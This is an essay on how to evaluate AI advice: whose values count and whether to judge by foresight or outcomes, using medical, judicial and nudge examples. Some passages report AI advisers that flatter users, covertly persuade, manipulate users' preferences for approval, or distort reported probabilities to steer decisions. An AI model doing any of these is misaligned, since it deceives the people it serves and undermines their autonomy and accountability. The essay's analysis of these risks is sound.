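# Who decides whether an AI recommendation was a success

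## Two questions behind every verdict on advice

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. Judges consult computed estimates of whether a defendant will be arrested again, child welfare workers see a risk score beside a report of neglect, and chatbot users ask what to do about a sore knee or a difficult boss. The source of the recommendation is the adviser, and the person who chooses whether to follow it is the decision-maker. Patients, managers, regulators and researchers later want to know whether the advice worked.

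Whether a recommendation worked depends on two questions. The first is whose values to judge it by. A patient, the hospital that bought the software, the company that built it and the public that pays for the hospital may rank the same results differently. The second is what point in time to judge it from. An evaluator can look at what followed the advice, or at what a well-informed person could have expected when the adviser gave it. People who disagree about whether a recommendation was good have often answered different questions.

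Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has names for the pieces. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, describe a decision problem as an uncertain state of the world, a set of possible actions, some information about the state, and a rule that assigns a score to each action in each state. Such a rule is a payoff function: it says how good each outcome of each action is, according to some person or body. The realized outcome is what in fact happened after the decision. The ex-ante expected value of an option (*ex ante* means "beforehand") is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities that the information available at the time supported:

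expected value of action a = Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ)

Here θ is a possible state, q(θ) is its probability, and S(a, θ) is the payoff from taking action a in that state.

Hullman and her co-authors illustrate the difference with an experiment in which a participant sees a weather forecast and decides to carry an umbrella, but it does not rain. A researcher who marks the choice as wrong because it stayed dry has judged by the realized outcome. Hullman and her co-authors would instead ask whether carrying the umbrella maximized the participant's expected payoff given the forecast, and whether the researcher had explained how the answers would be scored. Without that explanation, someone who hates getting wet and someone who hates carrying things will sensibly make different choices from the same forecast. Researchers often omit this explanation. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to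 find flaws in people's choices, Hullman and her co-authors found only 10 that had given participants, in even one condition, enough information to work out the best choice.

### One recommendation, three payoff functions

In an invented case, patients A and B have the same knee injury and the same two options. Surgery restores full mobility with probability 0.9 and causes a serious complication with probability 0.1. Medication gives moderate mobility for certain. Both patients value full mobility at 100 and the complication at 0, but A, who runs marathons, values moderate mobility at 80, while B, who mostly wants to walk the dog, values it at 95. The hospital scores full mobility at 100 and everything else at 0, so its AI system recommends surgery to both patients.

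For either patient, surgery has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. That is more than the 80 A would get from medication but less than the 95 B would get from it. For the hospital, the comparison is 90 against 0. Now suppose A suffers the complication and B recovers fully.

| Payoff function | Expected value: surgery / medication | Verdict on the advice | What happened | Verdict on the result |
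|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 90 / 80 | Good | Complication | Bad: 0, against 80 on medication |
| B's | 90 / 95 | Bad | Full recovery | Good: 100, against 95 on medication |
| Hospital's, for A | 90 / 0 | Good | Complication | Failure: 0, though medication also scores 0 |
| Hospital's, for B | 90 / 0 | Good | Full recovery | Good: 100, against 0 on medication |

A got good advice but a bad result, while B got bad advice but a good result and will probably thank the hospital. Most people in B's position would too, because about ninety in a hundred would finish 5 points ahead of where medication would have left them. The other ten or so would finish 95 points behind, so the average loss would be 5 points per patient, which someone who counted satisfied patients would miss.

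The hospital's payoff function makes surgery good advice for both. It gives a serious complication the same 0 as a contented life on medication, so surgery would score higher than medication at any chance of success above zero. B and the hospital agree on every probability in the case, so further research on knees would not resolve their disagreement.

Doctors have methods for eliciting numbers like 80 and 95. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes one called the standard gamble. An interviewer offers a choice between a lesser state of health for certain and a gamble that brings normal health with probability p and death otherwise, then varies p until the person has no preference. If the gamble risked the complication instead of death, A would have no preference between medication and an operation when the operation succeeded 80% of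 the time, and B would reach that point at 95%. The method is slow, and answers change with how the interviewer frames the question, so the numbers are less certain than they look in a table.

Real cases have more parties. Yu and his co-authors discuss a 14-year-old boy who is short, but not extremely so, for no known reason, and whose doctor could prescribe growth hormone. The doctor might weigh rare side effects and two years of daily injections against little or no added height, while the boy might think even a chance of two more centimetres is worth the trouble. The insurer and the drug company have their own stakes. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports that the language model GPT-4 recommended treatment when the researchers prompted it as a paediatric endocrinologist, but offered a scientific rationale for refusing treatment when they prompted it as an insurance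 representative.

A model with no assigned role still has to weigh outcomes. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models a cancer case and a heart case without any patient preferences, and had each model rate its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. When Basu added a sentence about what the patient cared about, every model acknowledged it every time, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. This is a pilot study, with only two cases and self-reported ratings, but it's still worth checking whether a model acts on a stated preference or only acknowledges it.

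*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, with 50 dilemmas that each offered two medically reasonable options. In 24 of them, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians chose the same option. The models were far more consistent. When asked the same question ten times, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. A hospital that installs one model applies roughly the same weighting of considerations to every patient, instead of the varied weightings patients get from different doctors.

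An adviser with the wrong payoff function can still give the right advice. The hospital's scoring is nothing like A's, yet it still leads to the right operation for A. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives a harder example, in which a patient, Alice, prefers longer life to comfort because she wants to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy fits her values best. A system designed to maximise years of life might favour palliative care, and that might be the right choice by Alice's own values if chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. Bob therefore can't decide whether to defer to the system just by knowing its objective.

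Record-keeping further complicates the question of values. Institutions can count only what they record, which is often a proxy outcome, a measurable result that stands in for what people care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives standard examples. Developers use re-arrest to stand in for committing another crime, and the cost of care to stand in for medical need. A proxy can move in the wrong direction. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise costs while improving health, so a system that uses cost to measure need would record the patient as needier even though their health had improved.

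Whether full mobility is the hospital's payoff function or a proxy for it depends on what the hospital wants. If its board cares only about full recoveries, B disagrees with the board about values. If the board wants patients to live well and counts full recoveries because surgeons can record them easily, the board has a measurement problem, and B's 95 is a reason to change the form.

### Why uptake is not success

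Researchers can measure whether people follow advice much sooner than they can measure whether it did them any good. The usual laboratory method is the judge-advisor experiment, in which "judge" means the decision-maker. A participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance towards the adviser that the participant moved:

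weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the participant adopted it outright.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which some believed came from an algorithm and others from earlier participants. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between the first guess and the advice that a person closes by revising. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds and then changes the answer to 152 has a weight of advice of (152 − 143) / (163 − 143), or 0.45. That was the average for people who believed the advice came from an algorithm. The average for those who believed it came from earlier participants was 0.30, at which the same person would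 have changed the answer to 149.

The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so moving towards the advice was wise. It cut our guesser's error from 21 pounds to 12. If the person had weighed 140 pounds, the same move would have raised the error from 3 pounds to 12. The weight given to the advice would be 0.45 in both cases, because the formula doesn't include the true answer.

People respond to the quality of advice, but they often have to infer it from a description of the adviser. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A flattering description of a poor adviser would therefore lead people to rely more on the advice and make their judgements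 less accurate. Obvious errors also deter people less than one might hope. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) asked participants to count the people in photographs of crowds. When the advice was double the true number, the weight participants gave it fell by only about 11 percentage points if it was credited to other people and 14 if it was credited to an algorithm.

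Averages also hide how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that someone who ignores the adviser seven times in ten and copies it the other three has the same mean weight, 0.3, as someone who always moves three-tenths of the way. A choice such as surgery or medication has no halfway point, so Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that the decision-maker goes with the AI when the two disagree. They keep this separate from the payoff. In the extreme case where neither the person nor the AI has useful information, every level of reliance from 0 to 100% produces the same poor score. Terms such as "calibrated trust" (trust that matches the adviser's reliability) and "appropriate reliance" (following advice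 when one should) add the standard that a measure of reliance alone lacks.

Conversation widens the gap between uptake and success. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, some students had four conversations with an unreliable model, which argued for the wrong answer each time, and others had four with a reliable model, which argued for the right one. In a fifth conversation, both models argued against a correct answer that the student felt about 95% sure of. Among students who had received no feedback on the earlier questions, 48% gave up the correct answer after talking with the unreliable model and 38% after talking with the reliable one, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's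 record mattered only when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. The unreliable model then persuaded 21% of students and the reliable one 67%. Even the 67% was not a success for the students, because both models were arguing for a wrong answer in the final conversation.

Harmless advice can also have high uptake and little effect. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75% reported following its advice. Their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted with the model about hobbies. But the researchers chose well-being as the payoff, and a participant who wanted a new job and got one might reasonably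 consider the conversation a success.

### Four positions

The first question is whose weighting of the outcomes counts. One view is that advice succeeds when it serves the person who receives it, by that person's own weighting. Another is that the weighting should come from the designer, the deploying institution or the public, who set the system's purpose and may answer for its effects on everyone else. The second question is whether to judge advice by its results or by what was known when it was given. Some evaluators judge it by what happened, compared where possible with what would have happened without it. Others judge it by what could be expected when the adviser gave it, regardless of later luck.

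Each answer about values can be combined with either answer about time. A hospital that audits its AI system by counting last year's full recoveries combines the institution's values with realized outcomes. A doctor who looks back at B's file and concludes that surgery was the wrong choice, even though the knee turned out excellently, combines the patient's values with ex-ante judgement.

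## The case for the user's values

If the knee operation goes badly, B will have to live with the result every time they use the stairs, while the hospital will only record another complication. The person who has to live with a mistake has a strong claim to decide which mistakes are worth risking, and so to have the advice judged by their own values.

Users also know things about themselves that no one else does. A surgeon knows more than B about the chance of a complication, and a good AI system may know more than the surgeon, but neither can tell from a scan that B values moderate mobility at 95, so someone has to ask B. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, describe a moral and a practical reason to give people's own judgements authority. Doing so respects them, and it promotes their welfare to the extent that they are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made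 them better off.

Finally, users ask for help with their own aims. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of a GPS device, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. He calls this a paternalism of means, not of ends. A device that took a driver to a salad bar instead of the requested steakhouse would have failed, even if the salad was good.

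The user's authority over values does not extend to facts. If B thinks that knee surgery nearly always fails, a good adviser corrects the belief and puts the chance of success at 0.9, but keeps using B's payoff of 95. In expected-value terms, the user has authority over the payoffs S(a, θ) but not the probabilities q(θ).

### Four versions of the user's verdict

An evaluator who judges a recommendation by the user's values still has to decide when to consult the user and how informed the user's judgement must be. One standard is whether the user approves of the advice when receiving it or acting on it, which a company can measure with a thumbs-up button. A second is whether the advice fits preferences the user stated beforehand. A third is whether the user would choose the same thing with full information and no errors of reasoning. A fourth is whether the user approves of the advice in hindsight.

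Often all four agree. Sunstein describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, he takes the medicines, and he is glad he was reminded. Any sensible way of consulting Luke leads to the same verdict.

Different measures of a user's values can conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would follow her stated preferences, while ordering the food would win her approval at the time. Carroll and colleagues worry more if developers have trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, because soothing her worries about health may achieve that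 more reliably than urging her to eat well. She would then eat badly, feel content and approve in retrospect, though her earlier self would have been horrified. The example leaves open what she would choose if she fully understood the risks.

A user can also approve of advice at the time and reject it later. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) discusses Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years in the sincere belief that he is eating sensibly. Suppose a chatbot had told Bill to carry on. He would have approved at the time, and the advice would have fitted everything he had said he wanted. If he had understood the risk to his heart, he might have chosen differently, and after a heart attack he would probably think the advice terrible.

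The full-information version looks the most principled of the four, but someone has to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a worker who could raise a monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. The extra £60 would do more good in retirement than it does now, but the worker cares much less about the distant future than about the present. Some theorists call that degree of impatience irrational and would remove it before asking what the worker "really" prefers, while others would leave it in. The two groups can agree about the worker and the pension and still reach opposite verdicts on the advice. Pettigrew thinks the evaluator should nearly always use the worker's own idea of rationality, provided that it doesn't rest on misleading evidence. The standard then stays recognisably the user's, but the evaluator has to accept some choices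 that an expert would call foolish.

### "As judged by themselves"

The best-known attempt to turn the user's values into a working test comes from outside AI. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", which change how a government or company presents options without removing any, such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter and cake at the back. They wrote that the aim was to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They described bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

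Sugden, an economist, objected that they were using the phrase in two ways. In one, the person really does endorse the nudge. For example, Thaler noticed his dinner guests filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. They had wanted to stop and were finding it hard, so Sugden considers it fair to conclude that they wanted the outcome. But he thinks such cases are far too rare to support the book's argument.

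Other accounts leave the judgement to a hypothetical person, the user as they would be without any mistakes. Sugden and two colleagues call this figure an inner rational agent, who has settled preferences but has to act through an error-prone psychological shell. They object that nobody has shown that this agent exists. If a careful, well-informed cafeteria customer also takes whatever is at the front of the counter, then removing errors does not reveal a preference for fruit or for cake, and the customer may have no underlying preference for the manager to satisfy.

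Sugden imagines asking Jane, an overweight customer who knows what dieticians recommend, why she usually chooses cake. She might say that she can't resist it, or that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that she will change her diet when she is older, or that experts are always changing their minds. Several of these answers probably involve some bias or wishful thinking. But Thaler had insisted that he and Sunstein just wanted to reduce "what people would themselves call errors", and only Jane's first answer admits an error.

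Sunstein replied that there are many clear cases. Many people, like Luke, have a definite goal that a reminder or a label helps them reach. Many others know they struggle with self-control. When he asked about 200 people online, 70% agreed that they had some issue with it. He also said that the test was meant to limit what a well-meaning paternalist may do, never to show that nudges aren't paternalistic.

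Sunstein conceded that a third group is harder. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he could lose by refusing, and he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against it, stressing how much he could lose by going ahead, and Thomas agrees again. He is content in both worlds, so the doctor cannot decide which advice to give by asking whether Thomas is better off by his own judgement. Sunstein concluded that the doctor would have to inquire into Thomas's welfare directly. The test would still exclude advice that left Thomas unhappy.

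In his 2018 response, Sugden was unimpressed by the survey because its question began "Many people believe", which nudged respondents towards yes. He preferred to look at what people do when offered a way to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a "panic button" that locked a gambler's account for a time. Users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. Sugden also thought Sunstein had conceded too little about Thomas, who might read a website with the opposite emphasis shortly before the operation and wish he had refused. Thomas's judgement depends on how someone has just described the choice, so it cannot settle how the doctor should describe it. Sunstein needs settled preferences to choose between Thomas's two judgements, and Sugden doubts that such preferences exist.

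Sugden is right about Thomas, and Sunstein is right about Luke. The difference matters when evaluating an AI adviser because a chatbot frames every choice it describes. A user's approval is evidence for a piece of advice only if the user would have been less likely to approve of worse advice. Thomas would have approved of either recommendation, so his approval is not evidence that either was better. An evaluator could test for this by giving similar users opposite framings of the same choice. If users approve of whichever option the framing favors, their approval measures the adviser's persuasiveness.

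### When advice changes the user

Thomas had no settled view, but the hardest case for the user's standard is someone who starts with one, follows the advice, and ends up with a different view.

Suppose B has the surgery, recovers fully and takes up running. B now values moderate mobility at 80, as A does. Before the operation, B rated surgery at 90 and medication at 95, so surgery was bad advice by 5 points. Under B's new values, surgery still rates 90 but medication rates 80, so surgery was good advice by 10 points. The verdict changed only because B's values did. B learned nothing new about the odds, and the second calculation doesn't count the lucky result.

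The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some of life's largest decisions have this form. In passages that Friedman (2015) quotes in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, Paul distinguishes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise from experiences that substantially revise their core preferences. Becoming a parent can do both. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, by Paul, concludes that it is not rational either to choose or to reject parenthood based on what you think it would be like for you.

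If she is right, preferences stated beforehand are a weak guide to such decisions, because they rest on a guess. Asking what the person would choose with full information doesn't solve the problem, since the missing information comes only with the experience, and the experience may leave a different person from the one whose choice the evaluator wanted to know. The evaluator also can't simply ask which set of values the person would rather have. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) points out that the earlier and later selves may also differ in their higher-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer).

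The later self's approval is not a reliable guide to whether a choice was good, even though the later self knows what the life is like. Pettigrew shows why with a case he adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby and is carrying a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child she conceives in three months will face no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child, would not exchange them for another, and will be glad she didn't wait. That future gladness is a bad reason to conceive now, even though it would make her sincerely grateful to an adviser who had told her not to wait.

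Pettigrew also has a counterexample to requiring approval both before and after, which seems an obvious repair. Someone without children values the life of a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, that person would value being a parent at 12 and being child-free at 8. They would approve of adopting both before and after, even though it takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12.

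Pettigrew's own answer, which he developed in the book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is that people choose on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. They should score each possible life by a weighted average of what it is worth to each self who would live it. With one present and one later self, and a weight w on the present one:

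value of a life = w × its value to the present self + (1 − w) × its value to the later self

The table applies this to two of Pettigrew's cases, using his weight of 3/4 on the present self, and to B. Anyone who stays child-free or takes the medication keeps their original values, so that life's average equals its original score.

| Case | Values before | Values after the change | Weighted value of each life |
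|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy parent: adopt / stay child-free | 128 / 120 | 12 / 8 | 99 / 120 |
| Happy parent: adopt / stay child-free | 8 / 12 | 128 / 4 | 38 / 12 |
| B: surgery / medication | 90 / 95 | 90 / 80 | 90 / 95 |

For the unhappy parent, the method gives the answer most people would want. For B, surgery is worth 90 both before and after, so medication scores higher at any weight. Taking up running made B pleased with the advice only by lowering B's opinion of the life B might have had. It did not raise the value of the life B has.

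The happy parent is more troubling. Pettigrew begins by saying it seems wrong for a government to steer a contented child-free person into parenthood merely because parenthood would change that person's mind. With these numbers, his method permits it unless the present self has more than about 97% of the weight. The result also depends on putting the two selves on one scale. Dividing the later self's numbers by 20, to 6.4 for parenthood and 0.2 for a child-free life, leaves that self's preference unchanged, but adoption then averages 7.6, less than the 12 for staying child-free. An interviewer can find out which life each self prefers, but it is much harder to establish that a parent's 128 and a non-parent's 12 are in the same units. An adviser would also need to know the weights, which Pettigrew admits are hard to discover and which many people have never set.

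Carroll and his colleagues study AI advisers that are rewarded in training for satisfying people. They model a user whose payoff function can change in response to the system's actions. In their simplest example, the user does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them after seeing some. He scores each showing at −100 with his original values and at +100 with his new ones. Suppose the system shows him such material three times, and that leaving him alone would score 0. By his original values, the total is −300. By the values he holds at each showing, it is −100 + 100 + 100, or +100, because he dislikes only the first. Looking back with his new values, he scores all three at +300. The full-information version gives no total until someone decides whether he judges better with his original values or his new ones.

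A developer who trained the system on either of the positive scores would be rewarding it for turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Holding the system to his original preferences avoids this, but the rule doesn't work in every case. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he succeeds, and continues to encourage him after he finds that he hates the life.

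They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either invites influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Under the most careful one, a system may act only if every self the user might become would rate its behaviour at least as highly as its absence. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing qualifies. Under another objective, the system is judged by the values the user would have developed without it. An adviser then gets no credit for approval that it manufactured, but the same rule also denies credit to a therapist or a teacher, whose job is partly to change people. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, want AI systems to reason about values as developing over the long term. Such a system would still need a way to distinguish growth from manipulation.

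How much chatbots change people's opinions in practice depends heavily on whether the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 users of a general-purpose chatbot they had built to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's position on a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 point. The policy never came up for four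 in ten users in the covert group.

People who ask for advice have raised the subject themselves, so in that respect their position is closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign. The comparison is limited because the researchers measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation, and an opinion about a welfare policy is easier to shift than a desire for children. Some of the effect may last, though. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, chatbots that presented social media favourably moved users' attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An evaluator who asks users for a verdict right after a persuasive conversation may be recording opinions that the adviser has just changed. The evaluator could at least detect the change by recording what users want before the advice begins.

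### Serving users without agreeing with them

If the user's values are the standard, good advice could mean advice the user already agrees with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people want this from an adviser. The researchers measured the values of 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom with a 21-item questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas. Two values conflicted in each dilemma, and the researchers treated the option associated with a participant's higher-scoring value as the one that the participant's values favoured.

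Three AI advisers then replied. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there would show care. The second also recommended the party, but because going would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means keeping the friendship going without overextending yourself. The first adviser matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons, the second only in its recommendation, and the third only in its reasons.

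Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. The adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option received 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their reasons and their recommendation and 29% for the one that matched only their recommendation. Its lead over each of the others is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2-point gap between those two could easily be. Sharing a participant's reasons therefore made no detectable difference when the adviser also recommended the expected option.

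An evaluator who counted agreement as success would have given the most popular adviser zero out of eight. That is a good reason not to measure success by agreement, but the study doesn't establish that disagreement serves people better. Park and her co-authors inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do. Someone who cares more about friends than about work may still be willing to miss this particular party, in which case the "disagreeing" adviser agreed with them. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody found out whether the contrary advice would have led to a better decision.

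Still, advice improves a decision only when it leads the person to do something different, so we should expect a useful adviser to disagree sometimes with the user's first inclination. B was going to choose medication anyway, and gains only reassurance from hearing it recommended.

People may want an adviser to agree with them more when they give up the final say. Park and colleagues then asked participants which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates. Participants no longer preferred the contrary adviser. The adviser that matched on both counts gained 13 percentage points relative to it, and no adviser was a clear favourite. Participants declined to use any adviser in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. These tasks differed from the first dilemmas in other ways, and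 participants could not see what the advisers would say, so the advisers' greater autonomy may not explain the whole shift. But once the system has sent the apology, users can no longer protect themselves by ignoring a recommendation they dislike.

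## The case for the designer's, the institution's or the public's values

The main reason for judging advice by B's values is that B, who chooses between surgery and medication, has to live with the result. That reason doesn't apply when the user is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, because other people suffer from the judge's mistakes. A defendant who is detained unnecessarily spends weeks in jail, and a defendant who is wrongly released may commit a crime against a stranger that detention would have prevented.

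Many people who use AI advice at work are, like judges, given authority for a particular purpose. The court, hospital or employer that gives them this authority deploys the AI tool to serve the same purpose. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes a loan manager who is lenient towards applicants of his own racial group, and a hiring manager who ignores the firm's affirmative action policy. Each might sincerely dislike advice to treat applicants as the firm intends. But they are making decisions for the firm that affect other people's lives, so their dislike isn't evidence that the advice failed.

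Users also make mistakes they don't notice. Xu and Dean cite one study in which doctors tested low-risk patients for heart attacks too often and high-risk patients too rarely, and another in which at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic errors in predicting who would miss a court date. Hot weather and a sports team's recent defeat have also influenced judges' sentences. No judge would defend letting a match result affect a sentence, so correcting that error would serve the judge's own values too. But judges can't report a pattern they haven't noticed, and a court can find it by comparing thousands of decisions.

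An adviser that tries to please its users may reinforce their errors. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it.

Even a personal choice can harm other people. A patient with a cold may want antibiotics on the small chance that they help, but taking them can promote resistant bacteria, which harm people who had no say. A chatbot that talks the patient out of taking them may succeed by the public's values but fail by the patient's.

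### Three claimants

People who reject the user's values as the standard disagree about whose values should replace them. The company that builds a system, the institution that deploys it and the public each have a different claim to set the standard.

The institution's claim rests on its mandate. The law requires a court to weigh public safety against the liberty of people who may be innocent, and the court is accountable for the result. If each judge used a personal weighting, two defendants with the same record would be treated differently depending on which judge heard the case. The mandate also limits the claim. A hospital can refuse to fund an operation because another patient needs the theatre more, but nobody has authorised it to decide that B's contented life on medication is worth 0.

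The public gives a court its mandate and includes people whom neither the user nor the institution represents. In practice, though, the public rarely agrees on how to weigh the outcomes, and few institutions ask it. An institution that says it is applying the public's values is therefore usually applying its own interpretation of them.

The company influences the advice most directly because its engineers write the objective, but writing an objective doesn't give anyone authority over the people it affects. A company can reasonably refuse to let its product help a user defraud someone, and the public's claim to protection justifies that refusal. The company's own interest is mainly in revenue, which is a much weaker reason to let it define success.

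### Advice as a principal-agent problem

Suppose the institution does have the better claim. Deploying a tool still won't guarantee the decisions it wants, because a person makes the final choice. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: a principal, such as a court administration, depends on an agent, such as a judge, who may have different aims. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model AI advice as a game with four steps:

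1. The principal chooses a rule that turns the tool's information about a case into a recommendation, "release" or "detain".
2. A case arrives. The tool has some information, such as patterns in a database of past defendants, and the judge has other information, such as how the defendant answers questions in court.
3. The judge sees the recommendation and decides.
4. The defendant commits a crime or misses the hearing, or does neither, and the principal and the judge each bear the cost of any mistake.

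The principal controls only the first step. A good rule leads the judge to decisions that score well on the principal's payoff function, even if some of its recommendations, taken literally, differ from what the principal would do.

In an uncomfortable extension of this idea, Xu and Dean describe a tool that alters the numbers it reports to offset its user's errors. Their loan manager, like most people, treats high probabilities as lower than they are. When the tool reports a 0.8 chance that an applicant will repay, he acts as if it were 0.67. If the tool has learned this habit from his past decisions, it can report 0.94 so that he acts on 0.8. The same method can correct for bias. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women, and a woman and a man should both receive a decision of 0.4, on a scale where higher is more favourable. The tool reports 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for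 the man so that the judge gives both 0.4.

The loan manager might thank the tool for correcting his arithmetic. The judge may have wanted to be lenient, or may have known that women return to court more often, a possibility Xu and Dean raise. Exaggeration overrides sound knowledge as effectively as it overrides prejudice.

Steering also stops working once the person notices it. Suppose a manager doubles the reported odds of repayment for some group he wants to favour. If the tool truthfully reports a 0.5 chance of repayment (odds of 1 to 1), he acts on 0.67 (2 to 1). If the tool reports 0.33 instead, he doubles those odds, and the lender gets the decision it wanted. When he works out what the tool is doing, he quadruples the odds, so the tool reports 0.2, and after another round 0.11. Eventually it reports close to 0 for nearly everyone, and he learns almost nothing from its reports.

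Xu and Dean show that if both sides expect this, the tool can convey only a range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", and the ranges get coarser as the two sides' aims diverge. If they disagree extremely, the tool makes the same recommendation in every case.

These results assume that the tool has the right answer and that the person has no information the tool lacks, which is seldom true of a judge. They still give an institution a practical reason to be honest, since it can lose the ability to inform its own staff if it steers them covertly. There is also a moral reason, which is that covert steering can lead to what Xu and Dean call "accountability laundering", where the public holds judges responsible for decisions that a tool's designer has secretly controlled.

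### When a recommendation becomes a default

Advice can distort decisions even when the principal and the judge agree about what matters. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a judge who expects to get in trouble for releasing someone against the tool's recommendation if that person then commits a crime, so the recommendation becomes a default.

Suppose that detaining someone who would have caused no trouble costs 1, and releasing someone who commits a crime costs 3. The judge hears the defendant, sees a recommendation to detain, and puts the chance of a crime at 20%. Release has an expected cost of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and detention 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so release is better. If the judge adds a personal cost of 2 for being wrong against the tool, release seems to cost 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and the defendant goes to jail. In general, after a recommendation to detain, the judge releases the defendant only if the chance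 of a crime is no higher than

cost of needless detention / (cost of needless detention + cost of harmful release + personal penalty)

The penalty lowers this threshold from 25% to about 17%. The judge is neither prejudiced nor careless. A court that counted compliance as success would record the detention as a good result, even though it was a mistake by the court's own payoff function.

The best recommendation can also differ from the decision the tool would make if it decided alone. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the judge and the tool each receive a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant commits a crime exactly when the two numbers add up to at least 1. The table shows the average cost per defendant, using the costs of 1 and 3 from above.

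| Arrangement | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, or tool alone | 0.375 |
| Tool advises detention when it puts the risk above 25% | 0.234 |
| Tool advises detention when it puts the risk above 50% | 0.188 |
| Same 50% rule, but the judge fears a personal penalty of 2 | 0.191 |
| Same 50% rule, but the judge never releases against the advice | 0.219 |

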